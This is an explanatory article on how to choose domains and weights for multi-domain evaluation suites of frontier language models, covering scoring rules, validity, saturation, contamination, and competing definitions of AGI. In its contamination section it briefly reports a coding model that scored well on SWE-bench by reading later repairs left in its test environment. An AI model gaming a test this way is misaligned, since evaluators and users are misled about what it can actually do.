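# Choosing domains for evaluating frontier language models: mathematics, programming, science, law and medicine

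## What a multi-domain evaluation suite is and what its scores can show

A multi-domain evaluation suite is a collection of tests from several fields that evaluators use to judge how capable a language model is in general. A language model is a program that takes in text and generates text in reply, and the most capable ones at a given time are called frontier models. Each test is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Each field, such as mathematics, programming, science, law or medicine, is a domain. Publishers report the results together, often as a single number.

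CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, lists three uses for evaluations in general: deciding whether to use a model for a particular task, tracking AI progress, and managing risk. These uses require different things from a suite. A hospital choosing a model needs to know how well it handles patient records like its own, while an economist tracking progress needs scores that remain comparable for years.

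### How a score arises

A benchmark is a set of items, each consisting of a question or task and whatever is needed to mark the answer, which may be the letter of the correct option, a number, a set of software tests, or a rubric (a list of criteria for grading an open-ended answer). *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a programming benchmark with 164 items. Each item gives the model the first lines of a Python function and a description of what the function should do. The model writes the rest, and a program runs the completed function against the item's tests, of which there are 7.7 on average. The answer counts as correct only if it passes all of them. Chen and colleagues preferred this rule to comparing the model's text with a reference solution, because very different programs can do the same job. In their data,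 programs that did not work often resembled the reference more closely than programs that did.

The model takes the test through a harness, which is the software, prompts and tools that connect it to the items. Whoever builds the harness chooses how to word the instructions, how much randomness to allow in the output, which tools the model may call and how to extract a final answer from a long reply. In *Why benchmarking is hard*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, varied the prompt and the randomness setting for one model on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread that chance could explain, since the test has only 198 questions. At a score of 77% the standard error is √(0.77 × 0.23 / 198), or about 3 points, so two independent runs would have to differ by about 8 points for the difference to be statistically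 significant at the usual 95% level. The harness made a larger difference on SWE-bench Verified, where the model repairs bugs in real software projects. Changing the scaffold, the part of the harness that operates the model as an agent, moved the score of OpenAI's GPT-5 by up to 11 points and that of the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15. A gap of that size between two models' published scores may therefore come entirely from differences in the harness.

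Answers also vary from one attempt to the next, so the evaluator has to decide how many attempts to allow. The usual measure is pass@1, the share of tasks that the model solves at the first attempt. If the evaluator runs the benchmark several times, every run counts as a fresh first attempt, and pass@1 is the share of correct answers over all of them. That is the rule in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the handbook of a company that ranks models. A looser measure, pass@k, counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. Suppose that two invented models, A and B, each make three attempts at a benchmark of ten items:

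| | Items solved 3 times out of 3 | Twice | Once | Never | pass@1 | pass@3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 17/30 = 57% | 8/10 = 80% |
| Model B | 6 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 18/30 = 60% | 6/10 = 60% |

Model B leads Model A by three points on pass@1 but trails it by twenty on pass@3. Both figures are accurate. Model A can solve more of the problems, but less reliably.

Real models show similar gaps. Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with 100. Chen and colleagues estimated these figures by making n = 200 attempts at each problem, counting the c correct ones and computing 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n include a success. A user would get the higher success rate only by recognising a working answer among the 100. Codex-S, a further-tuned version, solved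 77.5% of the problems at least once in 100 attempts, but 44.5% when the researchers chose one answer per problem by the probability that the model assigned to its text.

If item i earns a mark sᵢ between 0 and 1, a benchmark of n items has the score (s₁ + … + sₙ)/n. A suite's headline score is usually an average of its benchmark scores, with weights that someone has chosen.

### From single tests to suites

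Researchers used to test language models on single datasets or small collections of them. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) reports that models reached superhuman scores on GLUE, a set of language tasks from 2018, within a year, and on SuperGLUE, its harder successor, in about the same time. Yet the same models remained well below people at understanding language as a whole, so the tests evidently missed much of it.

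Hendrycks and colleagues responded with a broad benchmark, usually called MMLU. It has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, which students collected from practice exams and other free online sources. The largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 got 43.9% right, compared with 25% for guessing. Its scores ranged from 69% in US foreign policy to 26% in college chemistry, a spread that a test of either subject alone would have missed. BIG-bench, from 2022, was broader still. According to *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024), 450 authors from 132 institutions contributed 204 tasks that they believed were beyond the models of the day. The best models averaged under 20 on a scale where human experts would score close to 100.

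Developers still chose which tests to run, so broad test suites did not make models comparable. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) found that the average model had published results on only 17.9% of the 16 test scenarios it treated as central, and some prominent models had no test in common. The paper's suite, HELM, tested 30 models on 42 scenarios with the same style of prompting, which raised coverage of the central 16 to 96.0%. It also reported robustness, fairness, efficiency and other qualities besides accuracy.

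Evaluators of frontier models now rely on composite scores from longer, more practical tasks. For example, the Artificial Analysis index of late 2026 averages nine evaluations, with tasks that range from completing simulated office projects to making changes to open-source software. It does not include MMLU, BIG-bench or HELM.

### The inference that a suite invites

A score records only how one model did on certain items through a certain harness. Readers use it to conclude that the model is good at law or mathematics, then that it is capable in general, and then that it will do well at the job they have in mind. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, express this logic as M(F) ∧ A → I, where M(F) is the measurement of a set of models F, A is a set of further assumptions, and I is the inference. They took the approach from educational testing. *Where Assessment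 Validation and Responsible AI Meet* (2024) relates the measurement theorist Kane's argument that anyone who uses a test score makes at least three inferences, which he called scoring, generalization and extrapolation.

Inferring a model's ability in a domain from its score on test items relies partly on statistics. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three sufficient conditions: the items are independent of the model, so it has not been trained on them; they are drawn independently and at random from one population; and there are enough of them. These conditions support only a claim about further items of the same kind. Extending that claim from law exam questions to law also requires assuming that the questions cover the essential parts of legal work and that the scoring rule rewards what a competent lawyer would call a good answer. If either assumption fails, adding more items does not help,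 just as a thousand multiple-choice questions about contracts would not test whether a model can draft one.

Predicting performance in unseen domains from scores in tested ones assumes that whatever produced the scores also helps elsewhere, and that developers did not prepare their models for the tested domains in particular. The best-documented evidence on how far scores carry over comes from image recognition. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that when researchers rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, the field's standard benchmark, by the original procedure, models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new images, yet their ranking stayed intact. Rankings also held up on other image collections. This is a reason to trust "A is better than B" more than "A gets 80% right" when applying results beyond the original test. It is weaker evidence for multi-domain suites, because all of those tests were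 of one task, classifying images, whereas mathematics and law differ much more from an untested domain such as logistics. *Toward Generalizable Evaluation in the LLM Era*, by Cao, Hong and colleagues, describes the field's basic difficulty as using a bounded test set to evaluate models that might do an unbounded range of things.

Inferring from a test score how well a model will serve its users assumes that working conditions resemble test conditions, with similar inputs, the same tools and a comparable chance that somebody will catch a mistake. It also assumes that the score weights errors as the user would. An average over medical questions gives a missed heart attack the same weight as a missed rash. Freiesleben and Zezulka add that a rule for acting on scores should be fair across groups of people and cause no wider harm. They borrow Kane's comparison of the inference to a bridge with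 several spans, where the failure of one span can bring down the whole bridge.

The word "generalization" causes confusion in this literature because test theory and machine learning use it differently. In test theory, as *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) points out, it concerns whether a result would hold in other experimental settings, which is close to reproducibility. In machine learning, it means a model's ability to do well on tasks that differ from those it was trained or tuned on.

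### Construct validity, saturation and contamination

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. GSM8K is a fair measure of how well a model solves grade-school mathematics problems. Its makers also present it as a probe of informal reasoning, but a model that reasons well can still fail an item through poor reading or arithmetic. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that several imperfect tests of one ability should give a better estimate than any single test, because their errors average out. Averaging does not remove errors that the tests share, such as those caused by a multiple-choice format that all of them use.

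*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how 445 papers that introduced benchmarks dealt with validity. The papers were drawn from 46,114 articles from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing, covering 2018 to 2024 for three of them and 2020 to 2024 for the rest. A keyword search and then a language model narrowed these to 522, and 29 expert reviewers read those and kept 445. Of these papers, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of the definitions concerned something whose meaning is contested, so only about 41% of all the papers offered a definition that most researchers would accept. Just over half (53.4%) gave evidence that their benchmark was valid, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

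The counts are approximate. Two reviewers coded each paper in a sample of 46, and their agreement was moderate (a mean kappa of 0.524, where 1 is perfect). The review covers only conference papers, so it leaves out benchmarks that AI companies released without peer review.

A benchmark is saturated when leading models score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. In Epoch AI's podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, one speaker estimates that most benchmarks stay useful for months and very good ones for a year or two. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 text benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 29. Their index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the statistical noise, so it also picks up benchmarks on which the leaders are bunched together at a low score. Older and smaller benchmarks tended to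 score higher on the index, though the link with size comes partly from the formula, because the noise term shrinks as a test grows. Keeping the test items private made no visible difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If a test was valid, saturation may simply mean that models have mastered the task.

Contamination is the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data, or in material the model can look up during the test. A high score may then reflect recall or copying. Contamination can happen without any intent to cheat, because developers train on huge quantities of public text and most benchmarks are public. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes how IQuest-Coder, a fairly small coding model, beat much larger ones on SWE-bench. A developer then noticed that the test environment contained each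 project's full history, including later repairs, and that the model had been reading the solutions there. Bean and colleagues point to a subtler form. When a field spends years improving its results on one benchmark, it keeps the methods that suit that benchmark, which has much the same effect as leaked test items.

### The order of decisions

Many suites grew as their makers added whatever datasets were at hand. Liang and colleagues instead recommend listing what one would like to measure and then choosing what one can, so that the gaps stay visible. Freiesleben and Zezulka likewise start with the intended inference and then turn to the evidence. This suggests roughly the following order for building a multi-domain suite. The builder may have to return to earlier steps, but should settle the first three before seeing any model's results, because choosing domains afterwards can unintentionally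 favour a model.

1. Decide what claim the suite should support, about which models, and for whose use.
2. Select the domains, and set the share of the suite that each one takes up.
3. Choose the benchmarks within each domain, and with them the harness, the number of attempts and the scoring rule.
4. Check whether the domains measure different abilities. If two of them always rank models alike, the suite may be counting one ability twice.
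5. Test the models on unfamiliar work, outside the domains and formats for which developers could have prepared them.
6. Decide whether to combine the scores into one number, and see whether the ranking survives other reasonable weights.
7. Look for signs that the choice of domains favours one model.
8. Cut the claim back to what the evidence supports. A suite intended to show general capability may, at this point, support only a ranking of certain models on certain kinds of exam.

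## Deciding what the suite should establish: meanings of adaptability

Readers may take a high score on a multi-domain suite as evidence that a model is adaptable across cognitive tasks. "Adaptable" can mean that the model does well in many fields (breadth), that it has no weak field (evenness), that training in one field improves it in another (transfer), or that it picks up new skills from little practice (efficient learning). These claims need different evidence, and a model can have any one of these properties while lacking another. A builder who doesn't choose among them will probably end up with a suite that supports a claim of breadth at most, because averaging scores from existing benchmarks is the easiest approach.

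### Four claims and the evidence for them

The evidence for breadth is a set of good scores in many fields, while evenness depends on the lowest of those scores. Suppose that the invented models A and B get the following percentages in five domains:

| | Mathematics | Programming | Science | Law | Medicine | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 92 | 90 | 80 | 50 | 48 | 72 |
| Model B | 70 | 72 | 71 | 69 | 68 | 70 |

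Model A has the better average, but it gets only about half of the law and medicine questions right. Only Model B supports the claim that a model scores at least 65% in every domain. A claim of evenness needs a minimum like this, because a model that scored 20% everywhere would be perfectly even. It also needs enough items in each domain. With 100 law questions, a score near 65% has a standard error of about 5 points, so Model B could easily score 69% even if its true accuracy were below 65%.

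A model can also have weak spots within a category where it scores well. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models simple questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, in families of four closely related prompts. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly at the first attempt, but averaged only 85.8% when they had to get a whole family right. These models have breadth but lack evenness, even on easy questions. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers across all the models.

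Transfer is a causal claim, so scores alone cannot establish it. Direct evidence comes from an experiment in which researchers give one copy of a model extra training in, say, programming, leave another copy unchanged, and test both in other domains. If such training raised Model A's mathematics score from 84% to 92% and left its law score at 50%, that would be transfer, and it would make the model's scores less even. Model B's even scores might come from separate training in each of the five domains, with no transfer between them. Correlated scores do not establish transfer either, even when a single statistical component captures 90% of the variance across five benchmarks, as in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026). Bigger models with more training data may improve at everything at once.

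To show efficient learning, an evaluator has to set unfamiliar tasks and record how much practice the model needs to reach a given level. The leading models of March 2026 had breadth without efficient learning. They did well in many fields, but the best of them scored 0.51% on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a model must work out the rules of unfamiliar environments. *Tycho* (2026) reports that by 22 November the best score with the standard harness was 81.2%. A model could also learn efficiently but lack breadth, for example if it mastered a new game in a few moves but didn't know which two drugs are dangerous together.

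### Chollet's account of intelligence

Efficient learning has the most developed theory. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) describes two ideas of intelligence in the history of AI. One, which he associates with Marvin Minsky, is that intelligence is a collection of skills at particular tasks. The other, which goes back to Alan Turing and John McCarthy, is that intelligence is a general ability to learn tasks that nobody prepared the machine for. Chollet sides mainly with the second view and defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills.

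Chollet starts from chess. Nobody is born knowing how to play, so a person who plays well must have used a general ability to learn, and we can expect that ability to help with other tasks. A chess program supports no such expectation, because its developers may have written the skill into it or supplied enormous amounts of practice. Since developers can use prior knowledge or training data to produce skill at other tasks too, Chollet concludes that skill at a task never demonstrates intelligence by itself, unless the task is to acquire new skills across a broad range of tasks.

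His measure therefore sets the skill that a system reaches against what it had to work with. Without its technical detail, the value for one task is

(skill × generalisation difficulty) / (prior knowledge + experience),

and the system's intelligence is an average of such values over a stated range of tasks. Generalisation difficulty is the extent to which the task demands more than the system could take directly from its practice. Suppose that Models A and B reach the same level at an unfamiliar card game and start with 50 units of relevant knowledge each. If Model A needs 150 units of practice and Model B needs 50, the denominators are 200 and 100, so Model B comes out as twice as intelligent on this task.

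The units come from algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in an object by the length of the shortest program that produces it. No procedure can compute that length in general, so a practical test has to count something observable, such as examples or moves.

Chollet distinguishes three degrees of generalisation, in the machine-learning sense of the word:

- Local generalisation covers new cases of a known task. A program trained on photographs of cats and dogs shows it by sorting photographs it has not seen.
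- Broad generalisation covers a whole category of related tasks, including situations that the developers could not foresee. His example is a robot that enters a kitchen it does not know and makes a cup of coffee.
- Extreme generalisation covers entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything the system has met. In 2019 Chollet considered living things the only example.

He also distinguishes between situations that are new to the system and those that are new to its developer as well. If an engineer studies a set of images and writes rules for sorting them, the program has never processed those images, but they cannot test how well it generalises because the engineer had already seen them. Developer-aware generalisation is the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developer has encountered.

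This requirement rules out most multi-domain suites as tests of generality. Chollet's examples are GLUE and SuperGLUE, whose tasks developers knew in advance and could prepare for. In his view, a suite with more known tasks only measures more skills. The same applies to a suite of mathematics, programming, science, law and medicine if its question types are public, even if the individual questions are secret.

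### Whether it matters how a model learned

Most people who consult a suite want to know what a model can do. A hospital that needs summaries of patient records gains nothing from knowing that one model learned the skill from fewer examples than another. Chollet agrees for such cases, calling task performance a "perfectly appropriate" measure when the task, as first specified, is the system's whole purpose. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) also accepts efficient learning as one sign of intelligence but doubts that it covers everything people mean by the word.

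But the objection assumes that the user can list the tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) finds this difficulty in definitions based on economic performance. The definition in OpenAI's founding charter, for example, leaves unclear which tasks qualify and what share of them counts as "most". When the list is incomplete, how a model acquired a skill affects what its score predicts. If Model A's developer trained it heavily on questions that resemble the law test, its law score is a poor guide to how it will handle a statute passed next year.

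Even then, the user does not need Chollet's full measure. A law firm with only twenty marked examples of a new kind of contract needs a model that can learn from that little practice. If the model can do so because of its extensive earlier training, the firm still benefits. A suite for users can therefore measure how much practice a model needs at the time of use and ignore its earlier training. Researchers who compare learning methods need to account for both, but they can rarely do so for commercial models because companies seldom publish their training data.

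### The ten-area definition of AGI

Another approach measures how much of the range of human abilities a model covers. Its target is artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches people across that range. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman spoke of an AGI era. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither of them named a definition, a test or a threshold.

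In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To make this testable, they used Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence. Psychologists derived the theory from a century of test results using factor analysis, which groups tests on which the same people tend to do well. It has a general factor at the top, broad abilities below it, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), the definition leaves out six of the theory's 16 broad abilities, all physical or sensory, and forms its ten areas from the rest.

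Each area carries a weight of 10%. The published scores, in points out of 10, are:

| Area | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From decoding words to composing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | From arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, induction, planning, inferring rules from feedback | 0 | 7 |
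| Working memory | Holding and updating text, sounds and images | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new information from experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently and without making things up | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Perceiving, generating and reasoning about images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
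| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 earned 29 of the 30 points available for knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, but only 28 of the other 70. Its only zero was for long-term memory storage. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja, a co-author of the definition, and Hiscott (2025) explain that such models stop changing once training ends and start every session afresh, so they cannot keep what they learn in use. They attribute much of the loss in reasoning to weak visual perception. On Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of completing patterns of shapes, top models scored 15 to 40 points better when the puzzles were given as text. They attribute the loss in memory retrieval to invented facts. On SimpleQA, a test of very specific factual questions, GPT-5 gave made-up answers to more than 30% of the questions.

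Long-term storage also illustrates what *A Definition of AGI* calls "capability contortions", the use of a strength to cover for a weakness. A model with no lasting memory can reread a whole project's files at the start of each session. This works for a while, but it takes a lot of computation and fails once weeks of material have accumulated. A suite of short tasks would never expose the problem.

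The areas only partly match the domains of a typical suite. Mathematics has its own area, science makes up a fifth of the general knowledge area, and programming, law and medicine have no area. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left out specialised, economically valuable skills, arguing that a narrow product such as the iPhone can earn billions without being intelligent. Unlike them, Chollet would exclude abilities that people acquire through experience, such as reading and writing, because they are hard to tell apart from skills. In the ten-area scheme, learning something new counts mainly towards on-the-spot reasoning and long-term memory storage, which together make up a fifth of the total.

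Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to favour breadth, and they grant that other weights could be reasonable. If knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted for 20% each and the other seven areas shared the remaining 40%, GPT-5 would score 74%. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), the definition's proponents cannot revise the psychological theory to suit a result, but they do decide how to adapt the tests, weight the areas and combine the scores. A total can also hide a crippling weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that a model with 90% overall but zero for memory storage would suffer from a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, uses an average that penalises imbalance and gets 24% for GPT-5.

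The definition specifies tasks but has no fixed set of questions, so anyone can apply it by hand with the best tests available. This makes it harder to train for, but two graders may reach different totals. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Khoja estimated a 50% chance that a publicly released model would score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He later added a note to the essay saying that newer models had made him more confident in that forecast.

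### DeepMind's cognitive framework

In March 2026, Google DeepMind published a second list of ten in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which draws broadly on psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science instead of adopting one theory. Eight of the ten are basic faculties: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and restraint. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, are composite faculties that draw on several of the basic ones.

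Both lists include perception, memory and reasoning, but they differ in which other abilities they treat as basic. DeepMind lists learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition separately. Hendrycks and colleagues divide social ability among several areas, placing the understanding of other minds under reasoning and the reading of faces under vision. Conversely, DeepMind does not list mathematics separately, and it places knowledge of science, programming, law and medicine under memory, as examples of specialist knowledge. It also leaves out speed because speed depends partly on hardware, though Burnell and colleagues want evaluators to measure it alongside every faculty.

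The methods differ more than the lists. DeepMind's protocol has three stages:

1. Test the system on many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be secret and independently checked, and should vary in difficulty and format.
2. Give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a representative sample of adults who have completed at least secondary school.
3. Work out, for each faculty, what percentage of those people the system outperforms.

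The result shows where a system falls in the human range for each of ten faculties, with no overall total. A system below the human median in one faculty is likely to struggle with some ordinary work, however well it does in the others. This approach tests how even a system's abilities are, whereas the total score used by Hendrycks and colleagues rewards breadth.

What a suite can establish also depends on whether systems are tested with their tools. Burnell and colleagues would usually test the whole system, including built-in tools, because users interact with the whole system and developers often do not disclose its parts. They acknowledge that if the system can search the internet, a test of its memory for historical events becomes a test of searching. That may be acceptable when the claim is about what a product can do, but the result cannot support a claim about memory.

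DeepMind's paper contains only hypothetical profiles. It found large gaps in the available tests for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a public competition to fill those gaps.

### Whether human categories fit models

Both lists assume that categories found in people are useful for describing machines. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reject this assumption. They compare a psychological test of a language model to a heart-rate monitor strapped to a robot arm, which may show a number even though the robot has no pulse. Psychologists select and calibrate test questions on a particular human population, which does not include models. The trait being tested may not apply to models either, because psychologists derived it from the behaviour of people, who have bodies and social lives.

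The argument has a precise form. In a simple measurement model, the answer to question i is

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ,

where ξ is the hidden trait, λᵢ is how strongly the question reflects it, αᵢ is a baseline and εᵢ is noise. A comparison between groups requires measurement invariance: people and models with the same level of the trait must have the same distribution of answers. Consider a question that asks the test-taker to repeat ten digits. A person has to remember them. A model may still have them in its input, so that the question reflects its reading more than its memory. The two could then get equal scores for unrelated reasons.

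*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) provides some evidence for such differences. The researchers adapted three human tests for ten models. In one, the test-taker searches boxes for hidden tokens while avoiding boxes already ruled out. People averaged 0.90 out of 1 from memory and 0.98 when they could see their earlier moves, so remembering was their main difficulty. The models always had the full record of moves, yet several scored near zero on the harder picture version. GPT-5's score rose from 0.631 to 0.989 when the researchers added a text description that contained no new information. A low score for "spatial working memory" therefore reflected forgetting in people but trouble using a picture in models. However, only 11 people took this test. The study also gives the other side some support, because the models' results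 on the three tests correlated with their results on ordinary benchmarks, and the best models matched or exceeded the human range on text.

Hendrycks and colleagues defend human categories by arguing that humans are the only existing example of general intelligence, so a definition has to start from them. Burnell and colleagues reply that their framework concerns what a system accomplishes and leaves open how. A model that cannot plan, for example, will have trouble with long tasks, whatever the cause. Burnell and colleagues also expect that some human categories will prove irrelevant to machines and that some machine abilities will need new categories, so they call their list a starting point.

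The second reply works for a limited claim such as "This model does better than 80% of adults on these planning tasks," which describes performance and can be true even if the model plans very differently from a person. Readers go wrong when they expect the model to behave in other respects like a person with that score. A lawyer who passed the bar exam will generally know not to invent cases. Sühr and colleagues warn against assuming the same of models that do well on the exam, and mention three lawyers whom a judge in Wyoming sanctioned for citing cases that AI had made up. Burnell and colleagues themselves say that researchers still have to establish how each faculty relates to real work.

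Kearns argues instead for deriving the categories "bottom-up" from models' own results, because models and humans are different cognitive systems. But categories derived from existing benchmarks can cover only what those benchmarks test, and few benchmarks would have revealed that models retain nothing between sessions. Lists of human abilities are useful for finding such omissions, but they are a weaker basis for deciding that two tests measure the same ability in a model, which requires evidence from models.

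A builder who uses either kind of category still has to match the design to the claim:

| Claim | Suite design it requires | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth: good scores in many fields | Many domains, chosen in advance to represent the range that the claim covers; an average published with all the domain scores | Poor scores across much of that range |
| Evenness: no weak field | A minimum score set in advance; enough items to measure each domain separately; several formats and variants of each task | One domain clearly below the minimum, whatever the average |
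| Transfer: learning in one field helps another | Two copies of one model, only one of them with extra training in a chosen domain; tests of both copies in the other domains | No gain over the untrained copy outside the chosen domain |
| Efficient learning: new skills from little practice | Tasks new to both model and developer; a fixed allowance of practice; scores recorded as practice accumulates | Little improvement with practice, or far more practice than people or rival models need |

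## Selecting the domains and setting their shares

A claim about many fields, or about the weakest of them, depends on which fields the builder lists and how much each one counts. The mix of domains, skills and answer formats in a suite is its composition, and it can decide which model wins. In the earlier example, Model A averaged 72% and Model B 70% over five domains with equal shares. Suppose the builder had treated mathematics and programming as one technical domain, with a score halfway between the two, and given each of the resulting four domains a quarter:

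- Model A: (91 + 80 + 50 + 48)/4 = 67.25%
- Model B: (71 + 71 + 69 + 68)/4 = 69.75%

Model B now leads, although neither model's answers have changed. Equal weights are less neutral than they look, because their effect depends on where the builder draws the boundaries between domains.

### Four ways to list candidate domains

Academic subjects are a convenient starting point because exam questions already exist for them. MMLU started there, with 57 subjects, and so did *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a set of 2,500 very hard questions contributed by experts in dozens of subjects. A list of academic subjects leaves out work that nobody sets exams in, such as reconciling two sets of accounts or calming an angry customer. Each subject's share also tends to depend on how many questions are available. *Humanity's Last Exam* takes only multiple-choice and short-answer questions that a program can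 grade. This suits mathematics better than history, which probably helps explain why 41% of the questions are mathematical.

OpenAI chose the occupations in GDPval, a test of office work, by their economic importance. According to Epoch AI, the test covers the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP and, within each, the highest-earning occupations that people do mostly on a computer, generally five per sector and 44 in all. OpenAI says that professionals with over 14 years' experience on average wrote the 1,320 tasks, basing each on a real work product, such as a legal brief, an engineering blueprint or a nursing care plan. A grader from the same field then compares the model's file with a human professional's, without knowing which is which, and records a win, a tie or a loss.

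GDPval includes law and medicine as people practise them, and it gives a reason for including each occupation. It leaves out manual and unpaid work, smaller sectors of the economy, and subjects such as pure mathematics that employ few people. Each task requires a finished product, so GDPval tests little of the back-and-forth with a client who keeps changing the request. Economic value determines which occupations are included, but each has 30 tasks regardless of how many people work in it. A success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points with 30 tasks, and about 22 with the five per occupation that OpenAI has released. GDPval is therefore much better evidence of a model's ability at office work as a whole than at the work of lawyers or nurses.

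A third kind of list follows what users ask for. Chatbot Arena collects requests directly from visitors to its website, who put them to two unnamed models and pick the better answer. MixEval draws questions from existing benchmarks so that the mix resembles real queries. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) found that humanities and social science make up 25.5% of Chatbot Arena but more than half of MixEval. MixEval can use only questions that some benchmark already contains, which may explain part of the gap.

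Lists of requests leave out whatever people do not ask for. Visitors to a public website probably rarely paste in a patient's records, and users may stop asking for things that models do badly. How often people ask a question is also a poor guide to its importance. Questions about dangerous drug combinations may be rare, but a wrong answer could kill someone.

The last approach groups tasks by the abilities and knowledge they require, such as logical reasoning, attention or knowledge of the natural sciences, rather than by field. DeepMind's list of ten faculties is an example. This approach can reveal that two differently named domains test the same thing, but it leaves out much of what is particular to a profession. A model could reason well and know a great deal about social institutions without knowing the filing deadlines of a particular court.

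### ADeLe's demand scales

ADeLe, short for annotated demand levels, measures the demands that a test item makes. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) describes its 18 scales. Eleven are for cognitive abilities, such as quantitative reasoning and understanding other minds, and five are for broad branches of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual an item is and how much work it contains, both of which make it harder without requiring more ability. For example, ten easy additions that all have to be right are harder than one, but need no better arithmetic.

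An item gets a level from 0 (no demand) to 5 or above on each scale. In a well-known psychological test, Sally leaves a marble in a basket and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. Predicting where Sally will look may be level 4 for understanding other minds but is level 0 for quantitative reasoning. A separate measure records how hard the answer is to guess, since multiple-choice questions are easier to get right by luck.

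Each level has a written description and three example items, so a language model can do the labelling. Zhou and colleagues used one to label 16,108 items from 63 tasks on all 18 scales. An item's level does not depend on which models take the test, so a benchmark's demands stay the same even if the average score rises from 30% one year to 90% the next.

To profile a model, the evaluator runs it on the labelled items and plots its success rate at each level of each scale. The profile shows how high each demand can go before the model starts to fail. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales is given an item with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because the item needs level 4 on the second scale, where the model reaches only 2, and its surplus on the third scale does not make up for this.

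To make more accurate predictions, the researchers train a small statistical model, called an assessor, on the language model's past results. The assessor learns how demand levels relate to success. For a new benchmark, a language model labels the items with the same rubrics, and the assessor converts the labels into a probability of success on each item.

The ADeLe Team reports how well this worked for 15 language models using AUROC, the chance that the assessor gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gets 0.5 and perfect ordering gets 1. The mean was 0.825 (range 0.775 to 0.882) for new items from tasks the assessor had seen, and 0.797 (range 0.732 to 0.851) for items from unseen tasks. The small drop suggests that demand levels capture something that carries over between tasks. However, the most advanced of the 15 models was OpenAI's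 o1, and the team acknowledges that much more capable models and agents have appeared since.

Evaluators can also use demand labels to check whether a benchmark covers what its makers intended. For 14 benchmarks, the team compared the demands that the makers claimed to measure with those that the items measured adequately. The overlap was at most 40%, and it was zero for nine benchmarks, including the SAT and the LSAT, the American entrance exams for college and law school. A benchmark with no overlap may still test the demands its makers claimed, because a demand counts as measured only if the benchmark has enough items across the range of levels. For example, an exam full of moderately hard logic questions can fail the check.

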